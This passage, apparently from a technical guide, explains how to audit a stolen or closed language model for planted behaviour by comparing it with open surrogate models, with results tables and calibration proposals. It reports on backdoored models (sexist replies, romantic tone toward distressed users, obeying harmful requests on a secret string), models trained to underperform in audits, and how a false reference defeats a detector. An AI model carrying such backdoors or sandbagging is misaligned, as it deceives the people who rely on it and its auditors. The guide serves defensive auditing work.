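and the final score is the median of d(q) over all the questions. If the target scores 9 on a question and the others score 1, 2, 2 and 3, then d(q) is 7. Arbabi and Kerschbaum use medians because the steps on such a scale are not equal in size.

On the questions about China, DeepSeek-R1 scored 6 points above the other chatbots with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 7 points above with a Gemini model. On the questions about the United States, the difference was zero with both judges. The two judges often scored individual replies differently, but the same chatbot stood out with both.

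The researchers also asked Meta's chatbot 50 questions about the company. Its average distance was 0.052, compared with 0.027 for the other models, and the judges scored it 2.5 to 2.75 points higher. The open version of the same model, Llama 4, did not stand out. As with DeepSeek-R1, the behaviour may therefore come from the company's service rather than the weights.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum tested the framework on a behaviour they had planted. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on replies from DeepSeek-R1, which evaded questions about China, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with DeepSeek supplying 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the replies. The larger DeepSeek's share, the more the model differed from the other chatbots, and the difference was detectable after one pass through the data. An auditor without the true base can therefore detect a planted evasion by comparing the model with a panel of other companies'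 models, at least when asking about the right subject.

The researchers present the framework as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search for unknown behaviours. They recommend checking the panel by treating each member in turn as the target. If a member stands out on both measures, the auditor should remove it or audit it too. This check cannot detect a bias that the whole panel shares.

### Using the wrong baseline on purpose

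Researchers can measure how much a surrogate weakens an audit by auditing the same planted behaviour twice, first with the correct baseline and then with a surrogate. Haselhorst and colleagues did this in September 2026, using their method of fine-tuning a baseline to imitate the target.

Researchers planted backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One made the model respond to openly racist prompts with sexist remarks, and another made it take a romantic tone with users who disclosed severe emotional distress. The researchers tested both the right baseline, which was the Qwen model before this fine-tuning, and a wrong one, Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different tokenizer and longer activation vectors. To compare Llama with Qwen, they trained an extra linear layer that converts Llama's activations into Qwen's format.

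They then ranked their 518 groups of prompts by how badly the imitation failed on them. Ten groups were related to each backdoor. The quality of a ranking is its normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which in its standard form is

nDCG = [Σᵢ rel(i) / log₂(i + 1)] / [the same sum for the best possible order],

where rel(i) is the relevance of the group in place i. A relevant group counts half as much in third place as in first. A perfect ranking scores 1.

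| Backdoor | Part of the ranking | Right baseline (Qwen) | Wrong baseline (Llama) | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist replies | All 518 groups | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Sexist replies | Top ten | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Romantic tone | All 518 groups | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Romantic tone | Top ten | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Over the whole list, Llama kept 33–40% of the right baseline's advantage over a random order. In the top ten, which an auditor would read first, it kept only 13–21%. With a different measure of the mismatch, the top ten for the romantic backdoor contained no relevant group.

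With the surrogate, the mismatch on prompts that triggered the backdoors was still about 3 to 4 standard deviations above normal, compared with 7 to 10 with the right baseline. An auditor who happened to include such prompts could still notice the backdoors.

Some of the loss may come from the procedure rather than from Llama. The researchers matched the two models at a single layer, but with the right baseline they had used all the layers. They also tested only two backdoors, with one training run for each.

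A closer relative worked much better. Two other targets were versions of Llama 2 that outside researchers had trained to obey harmful requests whenever a secret string appears in the prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues used the ordinary Llama 2 chat model as the baseline, which comes from the same pretrained base but is not an ancestor of either target. The rankings scored 0.88 and 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. Requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks ranked near the top. This suggested that somebody had changed how the models handle dangerous requests, though it did not reveal the secret string.

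Even this result could have an innocent explanation, because any two separately trained assistants refuse somewhat differently. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect was too concentrated on harmful requests to be explained this way, but they had no formal way to separate tampering from ordinary differences.

Their test is closer to a blind audit than Wu and Che's. Claude wrote most of the 518 groups without knowing that any backdoor existed, and the researchers used the same groups for every target. However, they specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. The score also measures how good the ranking is, not whether someone reading it would work out what was planted. The method is less useful for a trigger such as a random password, since no ordinary prompt is similar to it.

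### Later work on missing and false baselines

Other recent audits still depend on a trustworthy baseline. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes a way to detect harmful fine-tuning from the weights alone, but the method needs a trusted copy of the base. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) presents a detector for open models whose refusals someone has removed. The detector compares the suspect with a reference model, and anyone who can substitute a false reference can defeat it without training anything.

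Auditors who have only the target's replies may still be able to detect a hidden intention. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) reports that a Qwen base model can pick up hidden signals in text written by an OLMo model, and vice versa. In one test, a base model from another family was significantly better than that family's finished assistant at distinguishing text by a model with a secret harmful intention from text by a model with no such instruction. This suggests that an open base may be better than an open assistant at detecting hidden intentions in a stolen model's replies. But the method selects from possible intentions that the auditor has already listed, and without known examples the auditor would still have to decide how high a score counts as a detection.

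Blind audits are difficult even for experienced teams. Kocher and colleagues describe two earlier exercises. In one, teams searched for the 52 planted biases, and some failed even after tens of hours. In the other, auditors examined two models trained to underperform on certain tests and three harmless decoys, and classified only one of the five correctly. The decoys made that exercise realistic, since a person auditing a stolen model does not know whether anyone planted anything in it.

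## Which open model should the auditor choose, and how should a finding be checked?

An auditor should usually compare the target with an open model from the same developer and at least one from another company. The same developer's model probably resembles the missing base more closely, which means fewer false alarms, but it may also have the behaviour the auditor is looking for. Neither comparison can show what caused a difference, so the auditor has to test the behaviour in the target itself.

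### Ranking the candidates

The more a surrogate has in common with the true base, the fewer explanations there are for a difference between the surrogate and the target.

| Candidate | What it probably shares with the true base | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| An ancestor of the target | Tokenizer, architecture and part of the pretraining | The target's developer may have continued the pretraining |
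| An open model from the same developer | Often the tokenizer, data filters and training methods | It may have the suspected behaviour too |
| Another developer's model with the same tokenizer | How the text is split | Different pretraining data and usually a different size |
| A model of similar design | Size and arrangement of layers | Different tokenizer and data |
| A model of similar ability | General level of skill | Almost everything else |

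The auditor should choose the surrogates before testing the suspected behaviour. An auditor who tries ten open models and reports only the one that differs most from the target can make almost any target look strange. Picking the model that behaves most like the target on the suspected subject hides the difference. It is safer to choose surrogates by how similar they are to the target on ordinary text.

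It also helps if the developer has released the surrogate's base version, because the auditor can then compare the target with both an open base and an open assistant.

### What open and closed models from one developer share

OpenAI has described what its open models share with its closed ones. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the GPT-OSS tokenizer extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini. OpenAI also reused GPT-4o's filters to remove dangerous material, especially about biological weapons, from the pretraining data. It then used reinforcement learning techniques similar to those for o3 to train the models to reason. It says this training gave them a personality similar to ChatGPT's. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* likens the whole post-training process to o4-mini's.

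GPT-OSS is a sensible surrogate for an OpenAI model from about the same time. It is less suitable for a model stolen in late 2026, because GPT-OSS's knowledge ends in June 2024. Its training data was also text only, mostly English, and weighted towards science and code, so the auditor should be wary of differences in other languages. Both GPT-OSS models have already been post-trained as reasoning assistants, so comparing the target with them can't isolate the effects of post-training. Similar reinforcement learning could also have given them the habit that the auditor suspects in the target.

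The auditor can compare the target with both sizes of GPT-OSS to check roughly whether scale explains a difference. The two models have 117 billion and 21 billion weights, but they share a tokenizer and their activations have the same length. If the target differs much more from the small model than from the large one, scale is a likely cause.

Google's *Gemma 4* announcement describes the open Gemma models as built from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page says nearly the same. That could mean anything from a similar design to shared training data. An auditor of a stolen Gemini model should still try Gemma, but shouldn't assume that the two had the same pretraining.

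Outsiders cannot even compare the tokenizers. *The African Language Tax* (2026), a study of how much different languages cost to process, left out Claude and Gemini because Anthropic and Google let users count the tokens in a text but not see them. An auditor who has the target's tokenizer file can compare it with a candidate's. If the thief took only the weights, the auditor can tokenize ordinary text with the candidate's tokenizer and run the target on the result. If the tokenizer were wrong, the target would receive unrelated tokens and predict the text very badly.

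### Looking for a common ancestor

If the target and a candidate have matrices of the same shape, their weights may show whether they are related. The auditor can calculate the cosine similarity between matching rows, which is 1 when the rows point in the same direction. It usually stays close to 1 for a model and its fine-tuned version, but is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016, for two random rows of 4,096 numbers. A high similarity across thousands of rows is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence.

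A low similarity is weaker evidence than a high one, because a thief can lower the similarity by reordering the hidden units. The auditor can also compare the matrices' singular values, which measure the strengths of their components and don't change when the units are reordered.

An auditor can also test a suspect model using only its predictions. The test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If a suspect model's predictions follow the order in which an open model saw its training data, the suspect probably descends from it. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the p-value, or the chance of getting a match at least this strong from an unrelated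 model, was at most 1 in 100 million.

This test works only for open models with a published training order, but it should still work after a thief has reordered the weights. It also showed that Pythia-2.8b-deduped appears to be mislabelled. The model is documented as trained on a dataset without duplicates, but its predictions matched the order of the ordinary dataset. That mismatch is a reason to check a surrogate's own history before relying on it.

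Similar outputs are weak evidence that one model descends from another. Kuditipudi and colleagues used an earlier method to compare the outputs of Pythia-1.4b with those of other models. Two fine-tuned versions had similarity scores of 0.82 and 0.77, but a separately trained Pythia model scored 0.80. Ten models from other families scored between 0.49 and 0.65. An auditor could use such a score to find a close surrogate, but not to prove that the surrogate is the stolen model's ancestor.

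### How much does a close surrogate help?

The training-order test itself uses a reference model, so it gives some idea of how much the choice matters. Any model finds some passages easier to predict than others, which makes the small effect of training order hard to detect. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore divide the suspect's probability for each passage by an independent model's and calculate

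ρ( log [p(suspect, xᵢ) / p(reference, xᵢ)], tᵢ ),

where xᵢ is a passage, tᵢ is the point in training at which the open model saw it, and ρ measures how well the two rankings agree. The reference removes only the variation that it shares with the suspect. An auditor who subtracts a surrogate faces the same limitation.

The researchers tested Pythia-6.9b-deduped against its own training order with different references. A smaller p-value means clearer evidence. These results used 20 million tokens.

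| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0079 |
| Average of three Llama models | 0.0039 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.0012 |
| Pythia-410m | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Average of 11 Pythia models | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pythia-1b | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Pythia-2.8b | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Pythia-6.9b | 8.0 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Family mattered more than size here. Llama 3 8B is close to the suspect in size, but Pythia-410m, which has about a seventeenth as many weights as the suspect, was a much better reference. Within the Pythia family, larger references worked better. Averaging 11 Pythia models was worse than using the closest one, so an auditor with several references should compare the suspect with each one separately.

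This probably overstates the advantage of choosing a model from the same developer. The Pythia models were trained on almost the same data, and outsiders don't know whether that is true of Gemma and Gemini. A poor reference also does less harm in this test than in an audit. Because the developer shuffled the training data at random, a poor reference makes a real effect harder to detect but does not create a false one. An audit has no such random shuffle, so a poor reference could also create a false effect.

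A method can become much less accurate with no reference at all. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) tried to identify which texts were used to fine-tune two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. With the exact checkpoint from before fine-tuning as a reference, the average AUC was 0.902 for one model and 0.942 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. A version of the method that used only the target model reached 0.609 and 0.638. Using the checkpoint only to choose which words to test did no better (0.562 and 0.618), so the benefit came mainly from subtracting the checkpoint's scores. A surrogate would presumably perform between the exact checkpoint and no reference, as DistilGPT2 did in the similar experiment by Ilić and colleagues.

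In Vera Zúñiga's repeated-token study, two models from the same family agreed an average of 20 percentage points more often than other pairs. For models with the same tokenizer, the increase was 12 points. The method matched 10 of 12 models (83%) to the right family, compared with a chance rate of 14%. The study did not control for training data, so it can't show why models in a family are alike.

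The auditor should run both models at the same numerical precision. In the same study, storing a model's weights in 8 bits left 90% of its choices unchanged, but a common way of rounding them to 4 bits left only 18% unchanged. The study's meaningless input probably exaggerates this effect, because no next token is much more likely than the others after such input. Even so, if the stolen copy is quantised, as miqu was, the auditor should quantise the surrogate in the same way.

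The closest model isn't the best choice for every method. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder of Jiralerspong and Bricken can struggle with close relatives, so an auditor who uses it should include a more distant surrogate.

### A calibration trial

An auditor can measure how much a surrogate misses by first testing it on a model with a known planted behaviour. The following trial is a proposal, and nobody appears to have published a complete version of it.

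1. Choose an open model whose base is public. OLMo 2 is a good candidate because its base and several later stages of training are all available.
2. Post-train the base on ordinary assistant data with a planted behaviour mixed in. Train a control copy on the same prompts, but with normal answers.
3. Choose a surrogate that differs from this model in the same ways that the real surrogate differs from the target. For example, it might come from another company and have a different tokenizer and a fifth of the weights.
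4. Compare the planted model with its true base and then with the surrogate, using the same method. Do the same for the control copy.
5. Give the results to people who don't know what the planted behaviour is, and ask them to identify it.

Suppose an auditor repeats this with 20 behaviours, and the readers identify 18 with the true base but only 11 of those 18 with the surrogate. The surrogate then misses 7 of the 18 behaviours that the method can find, or 39%. The control copies measure false alarms, which occur when the readers report one of the planted behaviours in a control.

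The trial needs a fair number of behaviours. If a surrogate finds all the behaviours in a trial of five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, because a method with that miss rate would find all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Finding every behaviour in a trial of 20 would lower this upper limit to 14%.

Haselhorst and colleagues ran part of such a trial by testing two backdoors with the right baseline and then with Llama. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* also comes close to such a trial, using planted objectives and a panel of open models. Petrowitsch and colleagues have made a trial easier to run by releasing five backdoored models, their training data and the code. An auditor could rerun the comparisons with a surrogate in place of the original Qwen model and see which backdoors are still detectable. The backdoors are narrow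 changes to a small model, so the results would probably be better than on a stolen frontier model.

### How many features would an auditor have to check?

Most features that a crosscoder assigns to one model are unimportant, so even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. Take the 6,554 or so features that Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved for each model, and suppose that 10 of the target's matter. If a screen flags a share h of the important features (the hit rate) and a share f of the others (the false-alarm rate), then

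number flagged = 10h + 6,544f

share of flagged features that matter = 10h / (10h + 6,544f).

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Important features flagged | Other features flagged | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 654 | 1.4% |
| 90% | 5% | 9 | 327 | 2.7% |
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 65 | 12% |
| 60% | 1% | 6 | 65 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 7 | 58% |

A false-alarm rate of around 5% seems realistic. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, Claude flagged 3.8% of Qwen's reserved features and 5.4% of Llama's. If each flagged feature takes 20 minutes to check, the auditor would spend 112 hours on 336 features. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce this to 25 hours.

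Adding a steering test as a second screen helps a lot. If it keeps 80% of the important features and 5% of the others, about 7 important and 16 unimportant features remain, so nearly a third of the list is important. But the two screens together miss about 3 of the 10 important features.

The auditor could also keep only the features that two surrogates both flag. If their false alarms were independent, a rate of 5% for each surrogate would fall to 0.25% for both, leaving only 16 unimportant features. In practice the improvement would be smaller because the surrogates would share some false alarms. For example, two small open models would lack the same advanced skills, so both would make those skills look suspicious.

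None of this helps with a behaviour for which the crosscoder never learned a feature.

### Checking a finding

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends treating a model-exclusive feature as a hypothesis, partly because current methods can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an existing one that training has rotated.

The easiest check is to test the suspected behaviour directly in the target with new prompts. If the feature seems to concern one political party, the auditor can ask matching questions about another party and see whether the replies differ. The output comparison that Kempf and colleagues tested needs only replies, so the auditor can also include closed commercial models. If the target doesn't show the behaviour, the finding may be an artefact, but the behaviour could also depend on a hidden trigger.

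If the behaviour does appear, the auditor should repeat the comparison with other surrogates and retrain the crosscoder from different random starting points. A difference that appears with only one surrogate probably reflects that surrogate more than the target.

The next check is steering, because some features have a clear description but no consistent effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken found one in Qwen for the Falun Gong religious movement and one in Llama for Native American conflicts, but steering with them did not reliably change the replies. The auditor should steer throughout the model's reply. In the reference atlas experiments, suppressing the planted features only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength that worked during the reply. It also helps to steer with a random direction of the same length and to test unrelated prompts, because strong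 steering can disrupt a model in ways that look like a specific effect.

Matched controls can expose errors that all these checks miss. When Petrowitsch and colleagues compared a model backdoored to obey harmful requests with its base, refusal words stood out in the results. They seemed to have detected the backdoor until they checked their harmless control model. An auditor can't train such a control for a stolen model without its base and data, but can use controls in the calibration trial. For the stolen model itself, the auditor can control the prompts, for example by replacing only the suspected trigger with a similar string.

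### Wording a finding

A written finding should name the surrogates, the prompts, how the auditor selected the features, and any side effects of steering. Wu and Che recommend much the same for audits with a reference panel. Auditors should also avoid words such as "added", "removed" and "trained to" unless they have evidence about the target's earlier versions or its training data. The numbers in these examples are invented.

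| Evidence | What the auditor can write |
|---|---|
| A difference from one surrogate | "The target refused 60% of these questions and the open model refused 20%. The cause is unknown." |
| The same difference from several surrogates | "The target refused more of these questions than any of the four open models, which come from different developers." |
| A feature that only the target appears to have | "The crosscoder found this feature in the target and no direct match in the surrogate. The surrogate may represent the same concept in another way." |
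| Steering changes the behaviour, and controls do not | "Suppressing this feature reduced refusals from 60% to 15%. A random direction had no clear effect. The feature contributes to the refusals, but may come from pretraining or post-training." |
| A comparison with the true base | "Refusals rose from 20% to 60% during post-training." |
| The developer's training data or instructions | "The developer trained the model to refuse these questions." |
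| No finding | "These tests found no planted behaviour. In a calibration trial, the same method missed 7 of the 18 behaviours that it could find with the true base." |
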